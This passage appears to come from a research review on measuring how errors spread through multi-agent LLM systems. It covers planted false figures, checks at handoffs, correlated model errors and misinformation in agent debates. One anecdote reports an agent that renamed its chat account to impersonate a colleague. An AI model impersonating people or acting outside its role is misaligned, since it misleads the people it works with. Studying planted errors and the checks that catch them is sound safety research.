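Other chains make errors smaller. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three agents take turns drafting text on ten topics, each reading the question and all the earlier drafts. Their set-up also lists planted errors and longer chains, but the results they report are for errors the models made themselves. They split each draft into claims and scored the draft from 0 to 1, a higher score meaning that its claims were less well supported. In 250 runs with three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first draft to 0.272 for the last.

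They also matched claims between successive drafts:

| What the next agent did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 35.2% |
| Kept it | 21.3% |
| Weakened it | 19.4% |
| Deleted it | 11.4% |
| Made it worse | 7.3% |
| Wrongly changed or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| Turned the claim into a different one | 1.6% |

About half of the false claims survived each step in some form. The agents also lost some good material, and factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9%.

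Some of the improvement comes from a change of model. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 seems always to have written first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. GPT-5.3's average score matches the average for first drafts to six decimal places, and Llama's matches the average for third drafts just as closely. When a separate test varied the order, GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it wrote first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it wrote last. Reading earlier drafts therefore helped, but it cut the score by only about a fifth, rather than the third or more that the main comparison suggests.

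This result probably differs from the one for the outdated notice because of what models already know. They have learned a good deal about photosynthesis, one of the ten topics, so a later agent can correct a false claim about it from memory, which it can't do with news about a company's data source. Even among the ten topics, scores ranged from 0.27 for photosynthesis to 0.49 for black holes.

### Lost and damaged messages

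In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used matched clean and altered runs on a larger scale. They dropped or delayed messages between agents, cut parts out, replaced messages with old ones or altered their content. Only altering the content plants an error in the strict sense, but the study shows what lets a team recover from bad input.

The experiment covered 100 tasks, including shopping online, administering websites and fixing software. It used three models and three layouts. In the sequential layout, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and a fourth agent decides. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor gives the worker its task and judges the evidence. The flat layout is like the sequential one, except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent.

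Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 89.4% had a recorded consequence later in the run and 80.2% ended in failure. Some of these tasks would have failed without the fault. Among tasks that succeeded in the matched clean run, faults caused about 97% to fail in the sequential and hierarchical layouts, and 37% to 62% in the flat one, depending on the model. The scoring was strict enough that, for some tasks, a run could reach the right answer and still fail because the proper evidence had not arrived.

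The flat layout tolerated faults when its second route still carried good evidence. Its success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential layout's when the worker's evidence was lost on its way to the verifier, and 42.3 points higher when the evidence was altered on that route. When the fault came before the two routes separated, the gain was less than one point because both routes carried the same damage.

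Some teams recovered by taking another reading. In website administration tasks, the worker reads a series of tables. Of the 110 runs that lost one of these tables, 82 received a later one, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 all failed. Zhou and colleagues also tested a check that rejects faulty evidence and fetches it again. With this check, all 18 runs in the sequential layout recovered when only the first delivery was corrupt, but none recovered when the same fault also affected the replacement.

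Changing the model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat layout rescued 19% to 27%. This comparison favours the flat layout, which was designed to include a second copy without the error. Switching would not help a team whose two routes both start from the research agent's wrong figure.

Checking only final answers can also miss errors that agents accepted. In one smaller test of the flat layout, every run succeeded despite the fault, but in 97% of them some agent had accepted bad evidence. Failures can be hard to notice at first, too. Of the failures with complete records, 21% gave no immediate sign of trouble, and that share rose to 76% when part of a message was missing.

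### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Planting an error near the start of a run is realistic. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to trace the causes of 95 failed runs in multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run.

The kind of error planted, a single changed figure in a document, is less realistic, because most of the natural errors were bad decisions or invented facts about the state of the task. In one published run that Wang and colleagues use as an illustration, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

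In 72% of these runs, contrary evidence appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out errors that agents caught and repaired. The share of all errors that go uncorrected despite contrary evidence must therefore be lower.

Even a planted error with exactly the right wording may not behave like a natural one. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models on worked solutions containing planted mistakes, each followed by an admission and a correction. One model learned to recognise 94% of planted sudoku mistakes, but only 8% of those that a similar model had made by itself. Another recognised 83% of planted multiplication mistakes but only 20% of natural ones, even though the planted mistakes included exact copies of at least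 95% of the natural ones. The likely reason is that a natural mistake occurs in a context where the model is inclined to make it, and the same inclination makes it hard to spot. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were tested on toy problems, and in one of the six tests the recognition rate fell much less, from 100% to 78%.

Whether a model catches an error also depends on who appears to have written it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) finds that models often miss a mistake in their own output that they would catch if it came from outside. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The finding is encouraging for teams of agents, since a second agent reads the mistake as someone else's. But a second agent that is a copy of the first may share the inclination that produced the mistake.

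Planted errors could spread more or less than natural ones. A planted notice in an agent's instructions has more authority than most mistakes, so it may spread further. An arbitrary wrong figure may spread less, because an agent may catch it more easily than a mistake it would have made itself. Experimenters could get closer to natural errors by collecting mistakes their agents made in earlier runs and reinserting each one where it first occurred.

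## What happens to an error as each agent rewrites it?

To count adoptions, researchers have to recognise the error in each agent's output, and agents seldom copy one another word for word. In the company report, the wrong sales figure might take these forms:

| Agent | Statement | What a reader needs to catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent | Sales were $48 million | Last year's accounts |
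| Calculation agent | Sales grew by 50% | Both years' accounts, and a calculation |
| Drafting agent | Sales rose by half on strong demand | The same, plus evidence about demand |
| Approving agent | The case for expansion is sound | A view on how much growth would justify expansion |

A search for "48" finds only the first version. The last version may be true, since the actual growth of 25% might also justify expansion.

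*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports how often claims changed meaning in a baseline experiment. Claims passed through five stages, all run by the same model, and the researchers repeated this with five models. The share of outputs equivalent to the original claim fell from 74.7% at the first stage to 62.7% at the fifth. The share that added something to the claim rose from 10.0% to 14.7%, and the share that had drifted from it or lost it rose from 2.3% to 7.4%.

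Agents often have plenty of time to rewrite an error before anyone notices it. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the median gap between an error's origin and its visible symptom was two thirds of the run's length.

### 346 wrong numbers in financial reports

Singh and Pawar measured how much harder an error becomes to detect as agents rewrite it. Their researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer agents all used GPT-4o mini and worked on 140 questions about companies' filings. After the researcher extracted the figures, a program altered two or three per question, 346 in all. It changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. Each later agent saw only the text from the agent before it.

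Two detectors then examined every agent's output. GPT-4o, acting as a financial auditor, flagged suspicious claims without access to the correct figures. A simple program compared the numbers with the correct answers, the evidence from the filings and the researcher's unaltered notes.

| Output of | Caught by model judge | Caught by number matching | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
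| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

At the end, 82 errors (23.7%) escaped both detectors. The largest drop came when the analyst turned raw figures into ratios and yearly changes. The reviewer made little difference.

The share of errors caught in the researcher's output depended on the judge. Llama 3 70B caught 51.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%. Singh and Pawar didn't test Qwen on later stages, but they project that even it would catch only 60% to 65% of errors by the last stage, assuming its detection would decline as GPT-4o's did. They argue that no model can detect a wrong but plausible amount by reasoning alone. However, much stronger models now exist, and a judge that could open the filings wouldn't have to rely on plausibility.

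Singh and Pawar also don't report the judge's false-alarm rate. Without it, we can't tell whether the judge can distinguish wrong numbers from correct ones, because a judge that flagged every number would also catch every error.

### Hidden or gone?

Detection can fall either because an error is harder to see or because it is no longer there. If the writer leaves a company's costs out of a 400-word report, no detector will find a wrong cost figure in it. Singh and Pawar describe the 23.7% as surviving undetected, but some of those errors may no longer be in the text.

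Their second pipeline, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash throughout, suggests that many did. This time they searched for the altered number. With no checks in place, it appeared in 92.2% of the analyst's outputs, 65.9% of the writer's and 60.7% of the final reports. The search missed errors that no longer contained the number, so the error probably still affected more than 60.7% of final reports, but the study can't show how many more.

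Jamshidi and colleagues also have difficulty tracking claims that change form. They paired each claim with the most similar claim in the next draft, and treated a claim without a match as deleted. A sales figure rewritten as a growth rate might have no match, so some of the 11.4% of claims they counted as deleted may have survived in another form.

### A check at every handoff, or one at the end

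Singh and Pawar used the second pipeline to compare three arrangements:

| | No check | Final check only | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered numbers that reached the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The checks compared numbers with reference values. When a check between two agents found a wrong number, it passed a correction to the next agent. The final check ran after the last agent had finished, so it could not trigger a correction. The reports under "final check only" therefore came from an unchecked pipeline, so the difference of 2.3 percentage points is most likely chance variation between runs.

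Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But their experiment changed both the timing of the check and whether anyone could act on it. A final check that sent the report back with the right figure might have done much better. Xie and colleagues similarly found that detection barely helped when messages were not held back.

Checking early is still worthwhile because a program can compare an amount in the researcher's notes directly with the filing, whereas it would have to recalculate a growth rate before checking it.

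The checks at handoffs caught 266 errors, but in 87 of those cases the next agent removed the wrong number without putting in the right one. This left gaps in the reports and probably explains much of the drop in the quality score. The score measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report based on a false figure could still score well.

### Why the escape rates don't multiply

The three checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors. To predict how many would survive, Singh and Pawar multiply these rates:

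0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The measured figure was 16.2%, higher than the product of the three escape rates. The paper attributes the gap to checks that missed numbers because agents had rounded or reformatted them, for example by writing "$71.2 billion" as "71.2B". But the three escape rates already include such misses, so they can't explain the gap.

The multiplication assumes that each check is as likely to catch an error the earlier checks missed as it is to catch any other error. The first check caught 261 errors and missed 85. The other two caught only 5 of those 85, while the multiplication implies about 48. If a number's format got it past the first check, it probably got it past the others too.

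80 errors, or 23.1%, escaped every check, more than twice the predicted 10.6%. Only 56 altered numbers, or 16.2%, appeared in the final reports, so at least 24 of the 80 had disappeared from the text without any check catching them. The prediction came fairly close to the share in the final reports only because these disappearances offset part of the underestimate.

The 89.3% of errors that the third check did not flag is a share of all 346 errors, including those the pipeline had already removed. Only 24.6% of the altered numbers were still in the writer's output, and the check flagged 10.7%, so it caught roughly two in five of the errors that remained. The 89.3% is therefore weak evidence for Singh and Pawar's view that errors are almost impossible to recover once they are part of a narrative.

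The same problem affects the paper's claim that the process is a simple Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the next step depends only on the present state and not on how the process got there. The results from the first pipeline don't fit this. Consider the errors that at least one detector caught in the writer's output:

| Earlier result, in the analyst's output | Errors | Caught again in the reviewer's output |
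|---|---|---|
| Caught | 250 | 248 |
| Missed | 13 | 2 |

Both groups of errors were in the same state after the writer agent, but what happened to them at the next step was very different. Some errors stay easy to detect at every step while others stay hard, so an average escape rate describes neither group well.

Developers therefore gain little from repeating the same kind of check, but can catch more errors by adding a different kind. On the reviewer's output, number matching caught 67.1% of errors alone and 76.3% when combined with the model judge.

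### How a growing error can seem to shrink

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with unreported cases. If they detect half the cases in every generation, all the counts are halved but the ratio between one generation and the next stays the same. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* explains that estimates of R remain accurate if the detected share is constant, although the usual margins of error will be too narrow.

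A changing share does distort R. Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19*, simulated epidemics in which the share of detected cases rose or fell steadily. When it fell, the estimates of R0 were too low. For agents, the relationship from one stage to the next is:

measured growth = true growth × (detection rate at the next stage / detection rate at this stage)

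Suppose 100 agents hold an error at the first stage of a large system, and each adopter misleads 1.1 agents at the next stage on average. The last column uses the detection rates of Singh and Pawar's model judge:

| Stage | True adoptions | Detected at a constant 72% | Detected at the judge's falling rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 72 | 72 |
| 2 | 110 | 79 | 66 |
| 3 | 121 | 87 | 64 |
| 4 | 133 | 96 | 68 |

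True adoptions rise by a third, but detected adoptions fall by 6%. The measured growth factor averages 0.98 per stage instead of 1.1, so a developer would conclude that the error was dying out.

This calculation assumes that every missed error was still in the text. Some had probably dropped out, in which case detection of the remaining errors fell less than calculated, and the real bias is smaller. Dividing the detected counts by these rates would then overcorrect them.

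Searching for exact wording produces a similar bias. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) followed texts that Facebook users copied into their status updates. For one text about health care, 11% of copies introduced a change. A researcher who counted only the original wording would lose another 11% of the copies with each generation, so a true R of 1.1 would again look like 0.98.

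Epidemiologists address this by estimating the detection rate separately. *Unreported cases in the 2014-2016 Ebola epidemic* (Dalziel, Lau and colleagues, 2018) used tests on people buried in Sierra Leone to estimate how many cases the official count had missed. In October 2014, the count included about 68% of cases in the capital but only 27% in the district of Bombali. Reporting then improved, which can make R look too high. Developers could similarly have people compare a random sample of outputs from each stage with the source documents. The sample would need to include outputs in which the detector had found nothing.

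### Looser searches

A search that accepts small changes in wording finds more reworded errors but also more false matches. One Facebook text began as a statement that no one should die for lack of affordable health care. Later versions used much the same words to object to government involvement in health care. Such a search would count supporters and opponents together.

A wrong number can also match a record by coincidence. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested ways to trace numbers in papers written by AI research agents. One method accepted any number that matched an entry in the records. It found every traceable claim, but it also accepted 88% of deliberately wrong numbers.

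How well a method detects errors can depend on which model wrote the text. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compared two ways of identifying false statements in a memory that agents share. The first classified each sentence by what it asserted. The second searched for exact text, a citation of a false source or a declared false belief. The two methods agreed on every statement by Qwen models. With Llama models, the second method missed 1,524 false assertions and flagged 120 statements that asserted nothing false. If a developer used the second method to compare a Qwen team with a Llama team, any difference it showed could come entirely from the method.

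Rewriting can also turn a cautious statement into a false one. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) found that when AI models repeatedly retold a text, places and organisations tended to survive, while hedges and qualifiers quickly disappeared. For example, "Sales may have reached $48 million, subject to audit" could become "sales reached $48 million". Similarity scores may not catch this. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote medical reports and distorted how certain the findings were, yet the rewrites still scored as highly similar to the originals.

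### Leaving out the errors that fade

A definition can also bias measurements upward. Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, presents CHARM, a system for detecting errors in pipelines that retrieve documents and reason about them in stages. Mishra defines a cascading hallucination by four conditions:

1. One stage produces a factual error.
2. The next stage receives it as valid input.
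3. The next stage's output is consistent with that input but false.
4. The error is at least as large as it was before.

The fourth condition excludes errors that fade. Jamshidi and colleagues followed false claims from one draft to the next, and fewer than a third stayed the same or got worse, so the condition would exclude most of them.

This definition makes sense for an alarm, which should respond to the errors most likely to reach the final answer, but it doesn't work for measuring average growth. Suppose ten errors each start with a size of 1. Five disappear, two shrink to 0.5, two stay the same and one grows to 1.5. The average size is now 0.45, but it is 1.17 if we count only the three errors that meet the fourth condition, the ones that didn't shrink. The definition therefore makes a shrinking process look like a growing one.

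Mishra's test on natural errors is selective in the same way, because it covered 50 runs that had ended in a wrong answer. CHARM flagged 38 of them, and manual inspection confirmed 34 as cascades. Errors that agents corrected along the way could not appear in this sample, so 34 out of 50 does not estimate the chance that an error will cascade.

Comparing the size of an error between stages is difficult too. Mishra measures errors in retrieved material against the initial evidence, and errors in reasoning by their distance in meaning from the correct answer. Because these scales differ, Mishra applies the fourth condition only between stages of the same type. This excludes the step where an agent uses a retrieved figure in a calculation. In the company report, $48 million is 20% too high, but the 50% growth calculated from it is double the true rate. Whether the error has grown depends on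 how we measure it, but the calculation agent has adopted it either way.

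## Did one agent mislead another, or did all make the same mistake?

Agents can make the same mistake without exchanging a message if they are built on the same model or read the same faulty document. In those cases, counting wrong answers measures how alike the agents are rather than how far an error spreads.

Suppose three copies of one model answer 100 questions separately. They always get 90 right. On the other ten, the model learned outdated facts, and each copy gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.8. A researcher who sees only the answers, in the order they arrived, might treat the first copy as the source of the errors. Whenever the first copy is wrong, an average of 1.6 of the other two give the same wrong answer, so the researcher would report that each error causes 1.6 new ones, as in a growing outbreak. The true number is zero, because no copy received another's answers.

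Allowing for the average error rate hardly helps. Each copy is wrong on 8% of all questions, so the researcher would expect 0.16 wrong answers from the other two by chance and attribute the remaining 1.44 of the 1.6 to influence. The researcher has to make the comparison separately for each question. On the ten hard questions, the other two copies give 1.6 wrong answers on average whether the first copy is right or wrong, so its answer doesn't affect theirs.

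### Ian, Joey and the bridge

Social scientists face the same problem when friends behave alike. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, imagine two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. They may have become friends because both enjoy thrills. Or the bridge may be falling apart, so jumping is safer than staying. Holding Joey back would help keep Ian on the bridge if Ian is copying Joey, but not in the other two cases.

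Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone generally can't separate influence from similarity when a hidden trait affects both who becomes friends and how they behave. If Ian and Joey are friends, for example, Joey's past behaviour reveals something about Joey's taste for thrills and, since friends tend to be alike, about Ian's too. It therefore helps to predict what Ian will do next even if Joey has no influence on him, so knowing who acted first doesn't solve the problem.

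Some researchers had hoped to detect contagion using one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, so a stronger statistical relationship in that direction would suggest contagion. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. The relationship was still stronger in that direction in about 77% of the networks, when a valid test would have found this in only half.

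With agents, a shared model corresponds to the shared taste, and a shared document to the collapsing bridge. Unlike social scientists, developers usually know what the agents have in common, because they know which model and documents each one uses. They can also repeat the task without the message to see whether the receiving agent still makes the mistake, which nobody can do with Joey.

Someone who has only the public record of an agent network has neither advantage. In *Let There Be Claws* (2026), Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues studied Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and concluded that public traces aren't enough to determine how much of the activity came from human prompting. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) studied another network, where agents first followed others who wrote like them and showed signs of peer influence only months later. The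 accuracy of any estimate of that influence depends on how well it accounts for the earlier similarity. Some newer methods, such as the one in *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing* (2026), infer hidden similarity from the pattern of links, which helps if the links reflect the similarity that could be mistaken for influence.

### How often different models make the same mistake

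Agents can make the same mistake even when each is built on a different company's model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

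Much newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each model chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

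That correlation is enough to produce a false outbreak. If each judge is wrong 8% of the time and one of them errs, the chance that another errs too is

0.08 + 0.56 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.60

The other two judges therefore add about 1.2 errors for each error by the first. Counting those errors as spread from the first judge would give an R above one, even though the three models come from three companies and never exchanged a message.

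Hossain and colleagues also convert the correlation ρ into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

These three judges are equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. Errors were less correlated (0.21) among ten judges based on smaller open models, but those ten are still equivalent to only 3.5 independent judges. The correlation between strong and weak models' errors was just 0.07, so mixing them made errors more independent but meant including weaker judges.

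Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 missed the same 5.2% of problems, about two and a half times the share that the pairwise correlations predict. The ratio is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. Voting can't correct such failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

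Some of this agreement comes from the tests. A wrong option may be tempting to anyone, or the answer key may be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found cases where nearly all of 37 models agreed on a "wrong" answer because the test was flawed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for tempting options by using other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. Across 38 models and ten tests, pairs of models still failed together more than this baseline predicts. The excess was about half as large for pairs whose ordinary writing patterns differed most as for pairs whose patterns were most alike.

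Anyone measuring spread can treat these causes alike, since none involves a message. The important comparison is between agents answering the same question. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated unfamiliar quantities. Their errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from one model and at 0.59 between different models. After the researchers subtracted the average error on each question, the correlation between copies of one model fell to almost zero.

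### Three agents and one false passage

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that handles this problem best. The systems are "benign" because no agent tries to deceive the others, but some agents have read something false.

Becker and colleagues took 1,142 questions from three existing tests. WinoGrande questions are about which of two options fills a gap in a sentence, ETHICS questions are about whether an action is ethical, and Complex Web Questions are about facts that take several steps to find. For each question, Llama-3.3-70B wrote a false statement pointing to a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour, satire and propaganda. For example, one question is which neighbour of Vietnam has the calling code 855. The answer is Cambodia, but the planted passages draw attention to Laos,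 whose code is 856.

When a single agent read a relevant false passage, its accuracy fell by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. The style of the falsehood mattered little. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler usually lowered accuracy by at most 6 points, so the harm came from the false content rather than the extra reading.

For the debates, the researchers kept only the 395 questions for which two other models had judged the plain false fact misleading. On ETHICS, these false facts lowered a single agent's score by 57 to 81 points, compared with 27 to 43 for false facts in general, so the debates show how teams cope with unusually effective misinformation.

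Three copies of one model then discussed each question for three to five turns, speaking in a fixed order. None, one, two or all three of them had the false passage, with no hint that it might be wrong. In one version the agents voted at the end. In the other, which the researchers call consensus, the last speaker's answer counted.

In the exposure-matched baseline, three agents running the same model answer without seeing each other's answers, and a majority vote decides the result. The same number of agents receive the false passage as in the debate. The table shows the debate's accuracy minus the baseline's, in percentage points. Each figure is the average over three models and three tests, with the lowest and highest of the nine results in brackets.

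| Agents with the false passage | Debate with a vote | Debate with consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | +1 (−2 to +4) | +1 (−2 to +4) |
| 1 of 3 | −5 (−12 to +1) | −9 (−20 to +4) |
| 2 of 3 | +12 (−7 to +21) | +14 (−5 to +29) |
| 3 of 3 | +10 (−7 to +24) | +14 (−5 to +28) |

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote, and on ETHICS it was worse for all three models. Without that baseline, the debates would have looked robust. Suppose uninformed agents are right 85% of the time and misinformed ones 25%. If their errors are independent, a vote between two uninformed agents and one misinformed agent is right 79% of the time. A debate that scored 79% would therefore not show that the agents had corrected the misinformed one, because they could get the same score by outvoting it. Becker and colleagues call this effect dilution.

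When most or all of the agents were misinformed, the silent vote was usually wrong, and discussion recovered up to 24 points under voting. Llama-3.3 on WinoGrande was an exception, with debate scoring about 7 points below the baseline. Even after debate, three misinformed agents still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had read nothing false.

### More disagreement, not more persuasion

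Becker and colleagues also tracked how the wrong answer spread when one of the three agents was misinformed. For every case in which an uninformed agent disagreed with another agent in the first turn, they checked whether the uninformed agent had switched to the other's answer by the second turn.

| | Misinformed agent | Uninformed peer |
|---|---|---|
| How often it disagreed with a given colleague | 50–93% | 7–39% |
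| How often a disagreeing colleague then adopted its answer | 10–32% | 26–71% |
| Switches towards its answer per debate | 0.17–0.53 | 0.03–0.15 |

Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often than an uninformed agent's only because the misinformed agent disagreed with them much more often. In epidemic-model terms, it caused more exposures, but each exposure was no more likely to lead to adoption. Between the first and second turns, each was less likely to, partly because an uninformed agent that disagrees is usually right. Between the second and third turns, there was no clear difference.

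True information spread more effectively than false information. On WinoGrande, giving one agent a helpful true passage produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced only 25% to 28% of the loss from giving it to all three.

Agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). Under consensus, speaking last also gave the misinformed agent the final decision, which is why voting was safer when one agent was misinformed.

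Part of this gap may come from the way the researchers counted. The second and third speakers see a draft solution before they first answer. If the misinformed agent speaks first, the count leaves out agents that accept its answer immediately, because they never disagree with it, and includes only the more resistant ones. If it speaks last, the other agents give their first answers before seeing its answer. The higher figures are therefore probably closer to the probability that an agent adopts the misinformed agent's answer on first seeing it.

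### A one-sentence warning

The simplest remedy in the study was to add a sentence to every agent's instructions, telling it that any extra information "may be unreliable or incorrect" and to check that information against its own knowledge and the task.

When all three agents had the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus. The warning helped less when only one agent was misinformed, because the other two usually outvoted that agent even without the warning. The gains in that case were 6 to 10 points, on WinoGrande and for one model on ETHICS.

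A warning could also make agents distrust good information. When the passage was true, or agents got no passage, accuracy under voting changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. But with only 98 to 148 questions per test, a real loss of a few points could easily go undetected. The warning is still clearly worth using where agents read unvetted material, but a developer whose sources are nearly always right would do well to test it first.

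Adding a fourth agent to list unsupported claims before the vote changed 2% to 25% of final answers but never raised accuracy. On ETHICS, it lowered accuracy by 7 or 8 points for two of the models. The other agents had already stated their solutions when they received the fourth agent's report.

### Subtracting the errors that would have happened anyway

The design rule that follows is to report spread as a difference:

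spread = other agents that hold the error when connected − other agents that hold it with the same exposure but no communication

Both terms are averages over many runs. For the three copies at the start of this section, both terms are 1.6, so the spread is zero. If connecting the copies raised the first term to 1.8, the spread would be 0.2.

Becker and colleagues compare the accuracy of the group's answer, which is what a user cares about. Counting the agents that are wrong gives more detail, because in a team of five an agent can adopt an error without changing the vote. In their WinoGrande debates with one misinformed agent, 23% to 26% of the uninformed agents held the wrong answer by the third turn, compared with 13% to 16% in debates without any false passage. With two uninformed agents per debate, the misinformed agent caused roughly 0.2 extra wrong answers.

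The two sets of runs should use the same questions, models and instructions. Smaller details can matter too. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when it drew each answer independently, but found one when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. The baseline must also expose the same agents. Yu and colleagues likewise measure accuracy losses separately for common and single-agent exposure in six workflows.

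Few of the experiments described so far meet this standard, although Liu's second study did compare connected agents with isolated ones. The baseline matters much less for Xie and colleagues' random codeword than for a plausible wrong sales figure or a common misconception, because no agent would produce the codeword without having seen it.

### What the baseline can't separate

Agents in a debate see one another's messages and also answer several times, while each agent in the baseline answers once. A debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, and the baseline used 900 to 4,800. Some of the recovery among misinformed agents may therefore come from reconsidering their own answers rather than from reading other agents' messages. A further control could separate the two effects by letting each agent revise its own answer for three turns without seeing the other agents' messages.

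The instructions also differed slightly, with the false passage placed in the agent's role description in the debates and alongside the question in the baseline. Models may give these positions different weight, as Xie and colleagues' experiment with an outdated notice suggested. Llama-3.3 also ran with different randomness settings in the two conditions, but when the researchers repeated the baseline with matching settings, accuracy changed by at most 4 points.

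A difference between two totals can also miss changes that cancel out. If discussion misleads ten agents and corrects ten others, the net spread is zero, although twenty agents changed their answers. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the two counts separately, as Becker and colleagues partly do. In their five-agent debates, only 10% to 36% of misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Uninformed majorities mostly won by outvoting the other agents and seldom changed those agents' answers.

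Subtracting the baseline removes the mistakes that copies of a model would make on their own, but not the effect of their shared tendency to accept a particular mistake once they see it. Copies may also share knowledge that lets them reject the mistake. Each of these debates used copies of a single model, so the measured spread applies only to that model, and the spread in a team that mixes models would have to be measured separately.

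The baseline shows how many errors communication added but not which message added them. If the second agent misleads the third after hearing from the first, the total is the same as if the first had misled both. Researchers would have to remove one link at a time and repeat the comparison to find out how the error spread, which takes many more runs. Even with 98 to 183 questions per test and three repetitions, most of the measured effects of one misinformed agent had a margin of error of about 4 to 6 points, as large as many of the effects.

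## How do claims travel through large populations of agents?

R should be most useful in populations of thousands of agents, where an error can grow for many generations, whereas a team of six runs out of agents too soon. But R assumes that an agent's second exposure to a claim has the same effect as its first, and this assumption fails in the best simulations of large agent networks. Outside simulations, most of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where researchers can count replies but can seldom tell who convinced whom.

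### One source or two

In the Reed-Frost model, each exposure has the same chance of causing a new case, regardless of earlier exposures. Sociologists call this simple contagion. In complex contagion, adoption depends on how many of a person's contacts have already adopted. Someone might ignore one friend who joins a new website but sign up once three friends have joined.

Suppose two agents have the same 20 readers. Each reader has a 2% chance of believing a false claim if one agent asserts it, and a 90% chance if both do. One agent alone misleads 0.4 readers on average, which looks safely below one. Both agents mislead 18 on average, or nine readers per agent. If each assertion had an independent 2% chance of convincing a reader, the two agents would mislead only about 0.8 readers in total.

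No single R describes this claim, because the number of adoptions per adopter depends on how many adopters a reader can see. A next-generation matrix would predict 0.8 adoptions here instead of 18, because it adds up the adoptions each adopter would cause alone.

The arrangement of links also affects how far a claim spreads. Suppose 1,000 agents form a ring, each reads the two nearest agents on either side, and each adopts a claim once two of those four assert it. A single adopter convinces nobody, but two adjacent adopters convince their neighbors, and the claim spreads around the whole ring. If each agent still had four links but they were random, two adopters would rarely share a reader, and the claim would usually stop. In simple contagion, where one exposure is enough, random links tend to help a claim spread because they quickly carry it to agents that haven't heard it.

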